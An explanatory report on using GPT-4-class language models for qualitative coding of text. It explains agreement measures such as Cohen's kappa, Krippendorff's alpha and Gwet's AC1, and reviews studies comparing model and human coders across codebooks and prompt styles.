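# Can GPT-4-class models do nuanced qualitative coding through prompting?

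## What qualitative coding is and how agreement is measured

Qualitative coding is the practice of attaching labels, or codes, to passages of text to record what they mean for a research question. Social scientists, health researchers and software engineers code interviews, open survey answers, news articles and messages, usually as a first step towards a broader account of people's views or experiences. The work is slow because a coder reads every passage, often several times, and in many projects a second person checks the labels. Since 2023, researchers have tried using large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 as coders, instructing them in ordinary language instead of training them for the task. Whether this works depends a good deal on what kind of coding a project needs and how researchers score the results.

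### One answer, coded twice

*Approaches to thematic analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2023) draws its examples from a student's survey of people with pernicious anaemia, an autoimmune disease that limits the body's uptake of vitamin B12. One patient still felt unwell despite thyroid treatment and went back to the family doctor, "who told me there was nothing serious wrong with me". The doctor added that "sometimes we just have to put up with things". The patient typed this answer into an online form, but a coder would treat a line from an interview transcript the same way. Here are two sets of codes a coder might give the patient's answer.

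| What the patient reports | Code for surface meaning | Code for latent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Still unwell under treatment | Symptoms persist | The body contradicts the diagnosis |
| GP found nothing serious | GP sees no serious illness | The doctor's verdict outranks the patient's experience |
| "We just have to put up with things" | Advised to endure | Illness recast as ordinary life |

Surface (or semantic) codes record what the patient stated, and anyone can check them against the words. Latent codes record something the passage implies. The patient never writes that the doctor treated an illness as part of ordinary life. The coder infers it, partly from the word "we", which groups the patient's complaint with everybody's aches, and partly from knowing that people with this disease often struggle to get a diagnosis. Another careful reader might think the doctor was kindly offering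 sympathy.

The boundary between the two is less clear than the table suggests. Suppose the coder had written "GP is dismissive". The patient never uses that word, but the answer plainly describes a dismissal. Braun and Clarke observe that some researchers would label such a code latent merely because the participant did not use those words, while others keep the term for what a speaker assumes or leaves unspoken. A study can therefore report that a model handles latent meaning when it has tested little more than paraphrase, and readers can only tell by looking at the codes.

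Codes are also smaller than themes. A theme is a pattern that the researcher builds from many coded passages, and thematic analysis is the family of methods for doing this. Some themes only summarise a topic. "Experiences with GPs", for example, would gather whatever patients wrote about their doctors, and a researcher could set it up before reading any answers. A researcher could not have listed the anaemia study's "GP lottery" theme in advance. This theme was about the unpredictability of support. Even patients with a helpful doctor were anxious, because that doctor might retire or leave the practice and the next one might withdraw the treatment. Seeing that contented and discontented patients shared this worry took long work with the whole set of answers.

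### Where codes come from, and whether coders must agree

In deductive coding, the researcher applies existing codes, while in inductive coding, the researcher creates codes, and later themes, from the data. Many projects do both in turn. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) describes a typical sequence, in which four people coded 263 comments that participants had written while looking for security flaws in software. The coders began inductively, reading samples separately and creating their own codes, then meeting to agree on names. They then wrote a definition for each code, applied the definitions to the remaining comments, reviewed one another's labels and resolved conflicts through discussion.

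A codebook is the document that holds these definitions. A full entry contains a label, a definition, instructions for recognising the code, any exclusions, and examples. One code in the security study marks comments that name a variable or method in the program. The comment "I think it had something to do with inv and debug" gets this code because *inv* is an identifier in the program, but "header buffer capacity is not checked" does not. Another code in the codebook marks any comment related to security, which requires far more judgment from the coder.

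Qualitative researchers disagree about whether two coders should reach the same labels. In what Braun and Clarke call coding reliability approaches, several people, ideally including some who are new to the topic, independently apply a fixed codebook, and a statistical test then measures how often they agreed. High agreement counts as evidence that the coding is accurate. Framework analysis and template analysis, two methods common in applied policy and health research, also use codebooks, but mainly to record how an analysis develops or to divide a large dataset among a team with a deadline.

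Reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own method, has no fixed codebook. The researcher renames, splits and merges codes as understanding deepens, and often works alone. An analysis can be stronger or weaker, but there is no correct version to match, so practitioners object to scoring it by agreement. The choice of method also affects the codes people write. "Negative experiences of GPs" is broad enough for different coders to apply in the same way. "I know my body", a code from the anaemia study for the way patients claimed authority from living with their symptoms, depends much more on the analyst's own interpretation. Agreement statistics, and most of the scores that researchers give to models, apply to coding of the broader, shareable kind.

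### GPT-4-class models

In this report, a GPT-4-class model is GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o (first released in May 2024) or any model of similar ability from 2023 to early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark tests into an index on which GPT-5 is set at 150 and the best model scores 173. The original GPT-4 scores 122, ranking 187th of the 248 models listed in early December 2026, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, ranking 167th, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*.

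The original GPT-4 is no longer available through OpenAI's standard API, which other software uses to reach its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the first version of GPT-4o, and Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported a few days later that the shutdown had gone ahead. Two later versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, are still available, but OpenAI plans to shut them down on January 14, 2027. ChatGPT had already dropped GPT-4o in February 2026, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026). Most teams therefore cannot rerun a GPT-4 coding study on the model that produced its results. They can run the same prompts and codebook on a newer model, but that answers a slightly different question.

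### How a prompt sets the task

Prompt engineering means changing the instructions, definitions, examples or output format that a model receives, while leaving the model as it is. Three terms recur in the coding literature. Zero-shot prompting gives instructions and no coded examples:

> The code "dismissal" applies if a doctor brushed aside the patient's complaint.  
> Write 1 if it applies to the passage below and 0 if it does not.

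Few-shot prompting adds a handful of passages that already carry labels:

> "He said it was my age and showed me out": 1. "He ordered a blood test": 0.  
> Label the passage below in the same way.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasons before it commits itself:

> First write what the doctor did about the complaint, and compare that with the definition.  
> Then give the label, 1 or 0, on its own line.

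These can be combined freely, and prompts in published work tend to be much longer than the samples. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had models and people label texts from 14 political science studies. Every prompt had the same seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, definitions of the categories, rules for classifying, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. A long prompt of this kind is a codebook with some added instructions for the model, and the three human coders in the study worked from the same codebook.

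Camporese and colleagues built their prompts up in stages to copy how human coders learn a task. They first gave the model the names of the codes, then added definitions with examples, and finally added comments that the human coders had disagreed on.

Inductive prompts are different because there is no codebook to include. Lee, van der Lubbe and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*, gave ChatGPT a podcast transcript about living with diabetes and asked it to "label the text by codes as is done in thematic analysis", listing each code with the first words of the sentences it covered. This is also zero-shot prompting, but the model has to decide what to code as well as how to code it.

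### Agreement on a single code

Researchers usually score a model by comparing its labels with a set of human labels, called the gold standard. The term can overstate how reliable the human labels are, since a mismatch may come from an ambiguous text or a vague coding rule as easily as from a mistake by the model.

Take one code and 100 passages. The human coder marks 10 passages, the model marks 10, and 6 of these are the same.

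| | Model applies the code | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human applies the code | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Human does not | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 6 passages that have the code and on 86 that lack it, so raw agreement is 92 out of 100, or 0.92. This figure is high largely because most passages have nothing to do with any given code. Two coders who each marked 10 passages at random would still agree on most of the 100.

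Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To get $p_e$, suppose that each coder marks passages at the same rate but ignores the text. Both would mark a given passage with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56, which means the coders' agreement was a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the coders agreed less often than they would by chance.

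The rarer a code is, the more raw agreement overstates how reliably the coders apply it. In each row below, the coders disagree on 8 of 100 passages, so raw agreement is always 0.92.

| Passages each coder marks | Marked by both | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.04 |

In the last row, the model found none of the passages the human coded, yet raw agreement is still 92 percent. A model that never applied the code would score even higher, at 96 percent. This happens in real data. Camporese and colleagues point out that a useful code has to recur but stay sparse enough to separate one idea from another. When they scored models on their security comments, plain accuracy was above 75 percent, but correcting for chance cut it to about half that.

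Kappa treats the two coders alike, so it cannot show whether a model tends to add marks the human didn't make or miss ones the human did. To measure this, researchers treat the human labels as correct and report precision, the share of the model's marks that the human also made, and recall, the share of the human's marks that the model also made. In the first example, both are 6 out of 10, or 0.60.

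A more liberal model might mark 20 passages and catch 9 of the human's 10. Its kappa would be 0.54, almost the same as the first model's, but its recall would be 0.90 and its precision only 0.45. This second model would be much more useful to a researcher who plans to read every marked passage anyway. The first model would be better for reporting how common the code is, because its errors happen to cancel out in the total, while the second would give an estimate of 20 percent where the human found 10 percent.

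### More coders, and more codes per passage

Kappa in this form compares two coders. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number, and it copes with passages that some of them skipped. It works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha's expected disagreement comes from pooling all the coders' labels. In the example with 10 marks each, the pool holds 200 labels, of which 20 are marks, and two labels drawn from it at random differ about 18 percent of the time. The coders differed on 8 percent of passages, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.56, the same as kappa to two decimals. The two statistics differ more when one coder marks far more passages than another, because kappa uses each coder's own marking rate while alpha uses the pooled rate.

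Nakamura and colleagues, the three human coders in their own study, measured their agreement with alpha. They labelled the texts without discussing hard cases, because discussion would have given them shared understandings that were missing from the written codebook and unavailable to any model. This is stricter than ordinary practice, in which coders discuss a first batch before working separately. Human agreement figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable, since some come from coders who trained together and others from coders who shared only the same codebook.

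Many projects allow several codes on one passage. Agreement can then be measured with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes that both coders gave divided by the number of different codes that either gave. Suppose the human codes the anaemia patient's answer as *symptoms persist*, *GP sees no serious illness* and *advised to endure*, while the model codes it as *symptoms persist*, *GP sees no serious illness* and *thyroid treatment*. They share two of four different codes, so the similarity is 2 / 4 = 0.50. Jaccard similarity ignores codes that neither coder used, so these don't inflate it as they inflate raw agreement, but it doesn't correct for chance. It also counts differently worded codes, such as *told to live with it* and *advised to endure*, as different unless somebody first decides that they mean the same. In inductive coding, where the model invents its own codes, that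 decision can matter more than the calculation.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers conventionally call a kappa above 0.8 "almost perfect" and one above 0.6 "substantial", and the next two bands down are "moderate" and "fair". Lee and colleagues, for example, summarise an early test of GPT-3 against an expert codebook as showing fair to substantial agreement. The kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.61, so the highest was only just above the cutoff for "substantial".

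These bands are conventions, with no mathematical reason for a threshold at 0.6, and on a rare code a single passage can change the band. In the worked example, kappa is 0.56, which is moderate. If the model had swapped one of its wrong marks for a right one, the coders would have shared 7 passages instead of 6, and kappa would have been 0.67, which is substantial.

How well people do on the same codes is a more informative benchmark. Camporese and colleagues compare a model's kappa with the kappa between the human coder it replaces and a reviewer, reasoning that a model should not have to meet a higher standard than a person. A kappa of 0.62 is respectable for a model if two trained coders reach 0.65 on those texts, but if they reach 0.90, the model is missing something that people can see.

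## The case that a well-instructed model codes like a trained human

Besides reading the same codebook, two people who code alike have usually argued over early examples and taken spoken instructions from whoever runs the project. Often they have also written the definitions themselves. In *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, Dunivin (2024) pointed out that a model has none of this background and must work out each code from its written description. If the missing background explains most of a model's mistakes, researchers can fix them by writing down what the coders settled in conversation, and a capable model should then code about as well as a trained person.

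People also do badly with only a codebook, which gives this view some direct support. Nakamura and colleagues coded without discussing hard cases and reached an alpha of about 0.27 when deciding whether texts dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. They then wrote a fuller codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. On the same texts, their agreement rose to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with them at between 0.54 and 0.64. Part of the human gain may have another cause, since the three coders had written the new codebook and were seeing the texts for a second time, while the models had only the new wording. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions, so better instructions seem to help only models that can follow them.

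### Early attempts with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

The first models that researchers tried fell well short of experts. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 a codebook that psychologists had written for 668 children's questions in French. In this early test, kappa was 0.61 for whether a question called for a simple fact or an explanation, and 0.38 for its grammatical form. Two experts reached 0.88 and 0.90 with each other.

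Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, had better results with GPT-3.5 on four public datasets, including Donald Trump's tweets and BBC news articles. They argued, before Dunivin did, that researchers often clarify a definition among themselves without adding the clarification to the codebook. To account for this in their human benchmark, they had team members who had no part in the original projects code 100 texts from each dataset using only the codebook. On most codes, GPT-3.5 matched the original labels about as well as these team members did, though it couldn't reliably tell whether a tweet contained a hashtag.

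Chew and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had looked worse in the earlier test partly because the human coders it was compared with had developed the codebook. A claim that a model codes like a human can therefore mean that it matches someone who has only read the codebook, or that it matches someone who helped create it, which is much harder.

### GPT-4 on W.E.B. Du Bois

Dunivin gave GPT-4 the harder comparison, in a study of how news coverage portrayed W.E.B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights activist, and how he became the leading figure for understanding Black political struggle. The texts were passages from New York Times articles from 1970 to 2023, averaging about 94 words. The nine codes are difficult for people too, because coders have to track who is speaking and who is acting, and because Du Bois's scholarly ideas were so useful to activists that his roles as scholar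 and activist blur.

Two people who had led the work of developing the codebook coded 111 passages and settled their disagreements by discussion, and their final labels became the gold standard. In January 2024, Dunivin ran a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo on the same passages. Each prompt gave the model its role and the title and definition of one code, asked for two or three sentences of justification, and specified the answer format. The model made 999 judgments, one for each of nine codes on each passage. The prompts were zero-shot because GPT-4, when given coded examples, had used details from them to judge new passages.

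Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, the journal version of the study, kept the GPT-4 scores and added the agreement between the two human coders.

| Code | Applies when a passage... | Passages humans marked | Kappa, human with human | Kappa, GPT-4 with gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monumental Memorialization | mentions a prize, building or similar object named after Du Bois | 13 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
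| Activist | refers to his political or social activism | 23 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Collective Synecdoche | lists him with others to represent a culture, era or ideology | 26 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Mention of Scholarly Work | mentions or quotes his academic work | 24 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Social/Political Advocacy | mentions or implies activism, advocacy or critique | 51 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Out of the Mouth of Academics | has an academic engaging with his legacy | 30 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
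| Scholar | describes him as a scholar or intellectual | 27 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Coalition Building | describes his dealings with activist or academic organisations | 9 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Out of the Mouth of Activists | has an activist engaging with his legacy | 11 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

GPT-4 scored 0.60 or more on eight of the nine codes and averaged 0.68. The human coders averaged 0.76 (the published table has 0.78, but its nine values average 0.76). GPT-4 scored higher than the humans on two codes and lower on seven, five of them by less than 0.10.

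This comparison somewhat favors GPT-4 because the human kappas measure agreement between the two coders, while GPT-4's kappas measure agreement with the labels both coders finally accepted. When the coders disagreed about a yes-or-no code, the final label had to match one of them, so on average each coder differed from the final labels only about half as often as from the other coder. If the humans had also been scored against the final labels, their average kappa would probably have been closer to 0.88.

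Dunivin also varied the prompt and the model, with these average kappas across the nine codes:

| Model and prompt | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one code per prompt | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4, whole codebook in one prompt | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, one code per prompt | 0.34 | 0.29 |

With one code per prompt, asking GPT-4 for reasons raised its kappa on Coalition Building from 0.44 to 0.60 but made almost no difference to Collective Synecdoche. GPT-3.5 received the same prompts and still did badly on nearly every code, which again suggests that putting knowledge in writing helps little if the model can't use it.

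### Rewriting the codebook

Dunivin read GPT-4's justifications for its decisions to find out what the definitions had left out. When several showed the same misunderstanding, Dunivin changed the definition and tested it on the passages again. Some revisions fixed the mistakes that had prompted them but caused new ones elsewhere.

The code "Out of the Mouth of Academics" was originally called "Academic Repute". The human coders understood this as Du Bois's reputation among academics and used it when an academic had brought him up, but GPT-4 kept interpreting it as his standing as an academic. Dunivin tried many versions without success before giving the code its more literal title, which helped even when paired with the original definition. "Social/Political Activism" became "Social/Political Advocacy" because GPT-4 did not count social criticism as activism, even when the instructions specifically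 required it.

Other changes specified how much GPT-4 should infer from context. The Activist code originally applied when a passage "referenced" Du Bois's activism. Dunivin changed the definition to include activism "either explicitly noted or clearly implied through context", and kappa for that code rose from 0.73 to 0.81. When GPT-4's justifications did not reflect part of a definition, moving that part towards the front made the model more likely to follow it. Telling GPT-4 what to do also seemed to work better than telling it what not to do.

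Six of the nine definitions changed:

| Code | Passages humans marked | Passages GPT-4 marked, before and after | Kappa, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 27 | 44, then 32 | 0.46, then 0.61 |
| Activist | 23 | 10, then 24 | 0.48, then 0.81 |
| Mention of Scholarly Work | 24 | 21, then 25 | 0.58, then 0.71 |
| Social/Political Advocacy | 51 | 39, then 49 | 0.56, then 0.64 |
| Out of the Mouth of Academics | 30 | 45, then 28 | 0.59, then 0.63 |
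| Out of the Mouth of Activists | 11 | 21, then 6 | 0.21, then 0.30 |

Average kappa over all nine codes rose from 0.59 to 0.68, as much as GPT-4 gained from giving reasons. For most of the rewritten codes, GPT-4's totals also moved close to the human ones, though on the academics code this was largely because its errors cancelled out. The published scores imply that GPT-4 found 27 of the humans' 30 passages and added 18 others under the original version of that code, but found only 21 and added 7 after the rewrite.

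In 2024, Dunivin wrote that the new title "dramatically improved performance" on this code. The 2025 version claims more cautiously that no wording change dramatically raised kappa, but that the changes greatly reduced systematic error. The counts fit the later claim better.

### Rare codes and reused passages

Three of the nine codes had only 9 to 13 positive passages, so a single decision can change their kappas a lot. GPT-4 marked 10 passages for Coalition Building, 6 of which were among the 9 that humans marked. If it had missed one of those 6, kappa would have been 0.52 instead of 0.60, and GPT-4 would have reached the threshold on seven codes instead of eight. Even the perfect score on Monumental Memorialization could be partly luck, since a model that misses one such passage in ten would still find all 13 about a quarter of the time.

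A more serious problem is that Dunivin revised the definitions against the same 111 passages that supplied the final scores. The gold standard may well have been hidden from the model at all stages, as Dunivin wrote in the 2024 version, but Dunivin could see the labels while rewriting, so some of the gain may come from fitting the definitions to these particular passages. In the 2025 version, Dunivin warns of this risk and suggests holding back a separate test set.

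In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score interviews with mathematics teachers. Their refined instructions reached a kappa above 0.61 on five development transcripts, then between 0.49 and 0.61 on 60 held-out transcripts, depending on the rest of the prompt. The original instructions reached only 0.36 to 0.43 on the same 60. Refining the instructions therefore seems to improve agreement, but results on development transcripts can exaggerate the gain.

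The Du Bois study also had only one gold standard, and the people who made it had shaped the codebook together. Agreement with it is good evidence that GPT-4 can learn to apply one team's reading, but another team might have distinguished scholar from activist differently.

Dunivin recommends dropping codes with low agreement or applying them by hand, and hand-coding small datasets such as interviews, but argues that noise matters less in large samples. Researchers also need to check their choice of model. In later work, Dunivin found that GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper relative of GPT-4o, followed instructions much less faithfully and frequently returned "none" when told to classify authors as "man" or "woman".

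### A codebook with 54 labels

QualiGPT, a coding tool that runs on OpenAI's models, did much worse with a larger codebook. In *When Qualitative Research Meets Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested it on messages from a Discord chat server for people who build software for the streaming site Twitch. Two research assistants and GPT-4 first coded 200 messages inductively. The team counted labels with the same or similar meanings as matches and reported a kappa of 0.57, though it is unclear how they estimated chance agreement between free-text labels.

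The team then used the assistants' labels to build a codebook of 54 labels about social support. The assistants applied it to 200 new messages and reached a kappa of 0.73 with each other. GPT-4 coded the same messages three times, and its runs agreed with one another at 0.87. Its agreement with the assistants was much lower, at about 0.46.

Even the 0.46 is generous to GPT-4. It is a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more coders at once, and here it covers both assistants and GPT-4. The assistants' agreement with each other therefore pulls it up. If the figure is roughly the average of the three pairs, and $x$ is GPT-4's agreement with each assistant, then

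$$\frac{0.73 + 2x}{3} \approx 0.46$$

and $x$ is only about 0.33. The newer models did no better, with three-coder figures of 0.38 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5. GPT-4's agreement with itself is little comfort, since a model that misreads a label in the same way each time will also be very consistent.

Someone who shares Dunivin's view could fairly reply that the assistants had more preparation than GPT-4. They had spent close to a week on the first round of coding, including their discussions, and had then helped to build the codebook. GPT-4 had only the finished codebook, and Zhang and colleagues don't report rewriting it for the model. GPT-4 also had to choose among 54 labels, whereas each of Dunivin's best prompts covered only one. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) lists codebook complexity among the strongest influences on agreement and reports that scores are generally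 high for schemes with a few categories but vary widely for those with 10 to 30 codes.

A further test by Zhang and colleagues looks worse for the optimistic view. They gave GPT-4 a set of 50 messages with the researchers' agreed codes, which should have conveyed some of their shared understanding. On the other 150 messages, the three-coder kappa was still only 0.46 in the paper's text, or 0.42 in its table. But 50 messages can't illustrate 54 labels very well, so the result is better evidence about that set of examples than about what a careful rewrite could have achieved.

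### Short answers about climate change

GPT-4o came much closer to human coders on a simpler task. *A thematic analysis of what Australians state would change their minds* (Lee, Kirkland and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,857 written answers to a question about what might change the respondent's opinions on climate change. Two coders read 322 of the answers and agreed on six themes, including one for irrelevant answers. The prompt contained the survey question and the definitions of the six themes, and asked GPT-4o to return only the numbers of the themes that applied. It included no coded answers and did not ask for reasons. The two coders and GPT-4o then coded 400 answers separately.

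Lee, Kirkland and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance in a different way from kappa. For a yes-or-no code, it sets chance agreement at

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of passages that the coders mark. Take the earlier example of two coders who each mark 10 passages out of 100 and agree on 92. Chance agreement is now 0.18 instead of 0.82, so AC1 is 0.90 where kappa was 0.56.

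Chew and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa is so sensitive on rare codes. But agreement that a rare code is absent raises AC1 a lot. In the earlier case where the model found none of the human's 4 passages, AC1 is still 0.91. Dunivin criticises the measure for this reason. In the Du Bois study, for example, GPT-4's weakest code has a kappa of 0.30 but an AC1 of 0.89.

These are the Australian results, with raw agreement in brackets:

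| Theme | Human with human | GPT-4o with coder 1 | GPT-4o with coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing would change my mind | 0.96 (98%) | 0.96 (97%) | 0.95 (97%) |
| Evidence and information | 0.95 (97%) | 0.87 (93%) | 0.87 (93%) |
| Trusted sources | 0.97 (97%) | 0.94 (95%) | 0.95 (96%) |
| Action | 0.98 (99%) | 0.88 (91%) | 0.86 (90%) |
| Unsure | 0.99 (99%) | 0.98 (99%) | 0.98 (98%) |

Every value counts as "almost perfect" on the conventional scale, and for three of the themes GPT-4o was about as good as a second person. It did worse on "Action", the theme for people who said that steps by governments, companies or the public would change their minds. On that theme, the two coders disagreed on about 1 percent of the answers, while GPT-4o differed from each of them on 9 or 10 percent. GPT-4o applied the theme to about a fifth of the answers across the whole survey. If both coders and GPT-4o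 had marked a fifth of the 400, kappa would be about 0.97 between the humans and about 0.7 between GPT-4o and either of them.

The human benchmark was unusually demanding because the coders had already read 322 of the 400 answers and negotiated their meaning while developing the themes. The overlap also means that the definitions suited those 322 answers especially well, and only the other 78 were a test on new material.

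GPT-4o's mistakes on "Action" are the kind we would expect from Dunivin's argument. It made them mainly on responses that didn't really answer the question. One respondent wrote that everyone should be "mindful of everything they buy and use", to keep waste out of the environment. GPT-4o coded this as "Action", although the respondent never suggested that such behaviour would change their own mind. The human coders knew that the theme was about what would change respondents' minds, but the published definition also covers respondents who mention a change in how people behave regarding climate change, so the mistake is easy to understand. An explicit exclusion might have prevented it, but Lee, Kirkland and colleagues judged the agreement high enough and had GPT-4o code the remaining answers, at less than one US cent each.

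## The case that success depends on the kind of code

With a single prompt, GPT-4o matched a second human coder on three of the Australian themes but fell well short on "Action". GPT-4's results varied even more in the Du Bois study, with kappas from 0.30 to 1.00. Some researchers conclude that a project can learn very little from an average score. They think GPT-4 does well on codes that are clear, concrete and visible in the passage itself, and badly on codes that are vague or depend on the surrounding conversation. They also think the best prompt depends on the code, so coded examples that improve results on one code can worsen them on another.

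Liu, Zambrano and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Qualitative Coding with GPT-4*. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on 34 codes in three sets of educational data: tutoring transcripts, observations that children typed while playing Minecraft, and programs written by beginners.

### Ten codes for what a tutor says

The transcripts came from four hour-long online algebra sessions with six ninth-grade students, and the team scored the 990 lines that tutors spoke. The ten codes came from an earlier project, whose researchers had drafted them and then refined them with ChatGPT. Two researchers new to the codebook coded the lines separately, often with poor agreement, and then discussed their differences until they settled on one set of labels as the gold standard.

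Each prompt covered one code, and the model had to answer 1 or 0. The zero-shot prompt gave only the code's name and definition. The few-shot prompt added three example lines that fit the code, each with a short reason. A third version also gave some background on the study, the time and speaker of each line, and the three lines before the target line, which the model was told not to code. The team ran every prompt three times and averaged the kappas. The human column below shows the two coders' agreement before they talked.

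| Code | The tutor... | Human with human | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | prompts students to think or respond | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Clarification | restates something to make it clearer | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Greetings | builds rapport, apart from the lesson | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Feedback | comments on a student's work or understanding | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
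| Engagement Checks | looks for signs of attention | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Connecting to Prior Knowledge | links the topic to earlier learning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Software | refers to the tutoring software | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Guided Practice | supports students as they solve a problem | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Session Logistics | organises the session | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
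| Direct Instruction | explains or demonstrates without the student taking part | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The few-shot prompt has the highest average, at 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the prompt with context and 0.36 for zero-shot. But it scores much lower than the best prompt for Greetings, Guided Practice and Connecting to Prior Knowledge. Using the best prompt for each code raises the average to 0.73 and the number of codes at 0.70 or above from five to eight.

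### Why each prompt fails on some codes

Given only a definition, GPT-4 missed most lines that implied a code without matching its wording. It coded "So we got X minus three equals six" as Direct Instruction, but not "You want to get another six", where the tutor gives the instruction as a casual remark. Every line it marked as Direct Instruction was correct, but it found only 6 percent of the lines that humans marked. Guided Practice, Session Logistics and Connecting to Prior Knowledge show the same pattern, with precision of 1.0 and recall of about 0.10.

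Adding examples to the prompt led GPT-4 to apply the codes to more lines. For Direct Instruction, recall rose to 0.71 while precision stayed at 0.95, according to *Assessing the Potential and Limits of Large Language Models in Qualitative Coding*, an earlier conference paper on the tutoring data by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. (The journal article gives a precision of 0.75, which doesn't fit the kappa of 0.79.) With examples, GPT-4 overapplied Connecting to Prior Knowledge. It found 94 percent of the right lines, but nearly three in four of the lines it marked were wrong.

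The examples for Greetings included "All right, fellas". With this example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrongly coded 23 other uses of "All right" as greetings, including "All right, let's look at number one." These mistakes dropped sharply when the team removed the example. One example for Feedback began "No, not quite one x because you divided the negative three by three", and GPT-4 wrongly applied that code to 10 of the 11 lines that contained only the word "No". It seems to have matched a fragment of the wording rather than the reason the line deserved the code. Dunivin had left coded examples out of the Du Bois prompts because of similar problems.

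This makes the Greetings result harder to interpret. Greetings occurred in only about 2 percent of lines, so 23 false positives are enough to lower precision sharply. The few-shot kappa of 0.50 may reflect one unlucky example more than how well examples work for coding greetings in general.

Context should help when a line's meaning depends on its place in the session. Without context, GPT-4 coded "How you doing over there" as a greeting, although the tutor said it mid-lesson to check on a student. The error is partly due to the codebook, which defines Greetings to include lines "during the start or mid-session as an engagement check", so a person who followed it literally could make the same choice.

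Adding the earlier lines introduced a new error: GPT-4 often marked a line because the code applied to one of the lines before it, despite the instruction to use those only for reference. In their conference paper, Liu and colleagues counted how often each code appeared in isolation, meaning that none of the three lines above had it. This was true of 29 percent of Guided Practice lines and 26 percent of Connecting to Prior Knowledge lines, but 65 percent of Clarification lines and 60 percent of Session Logistics lines. Carrying a code forward does little harm if the code comes in long runs, but if it usually appears alone, most of the carried marks will be wrong. Precision on Session Logistics fell from 0.80 to 0.28 when the earlier lines were added.

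Some of GPT-4's success on Guided Practice could therefore be luck, with its habit happening to suit the code, but luck can't explain all of it. Someone who knew the human labels and copied each one forward three lines would catch only 71 percent of the Guided Practice lines. GPT-4 caught 87 percent, and 91 percent of its marks were right.

None of the prompts worked for Feedback. In the zero-shot runs, GPT-4 coded every "Perfect" as feedback, even when the tutor seemed to use it as filler. The humans treated "No." and the next line, "We're not going to multiply here", as one piece of feedback, but GPT-4 caught only the second line. Adding context lowered kappa to 0.15, even though whether such short words count as feedback depends on what the student has just said or done. With context, GPT-4 found more of the real feedback but also marked a great many other lines.

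### Minecraft observations and student programs

GPT-4 did better on the Minecraft data, where most passages make sense on their own. Children explored simulated planets and posted short observations. Two people coded 200 of these using ten codes, such as Comparison ("the grass is greener in the habitable strip") and Hypothesis ("this world is probably closer to the sun"). With the better prompt, GPT-4 reached an agreement of at least 0.74 on every code. The two people also agreed well with each other, at 0.73 to 0.97, partly because they had stopped halfway to discuss the difficult codes.

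The code Continuing Discussion marks an observation that carries on the same child's previous one. GPT-4 reached 0.85 when it was given the previous observation, and 0.88 when it was also given paired examples. A simpler method scored higher, at 0.93. The team turned each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and applied the code whenever the embeddings of two neighbouring observations were similar enough. They chose the similarity cutoff using half of the same data, so the 0.93 is probably a little high.

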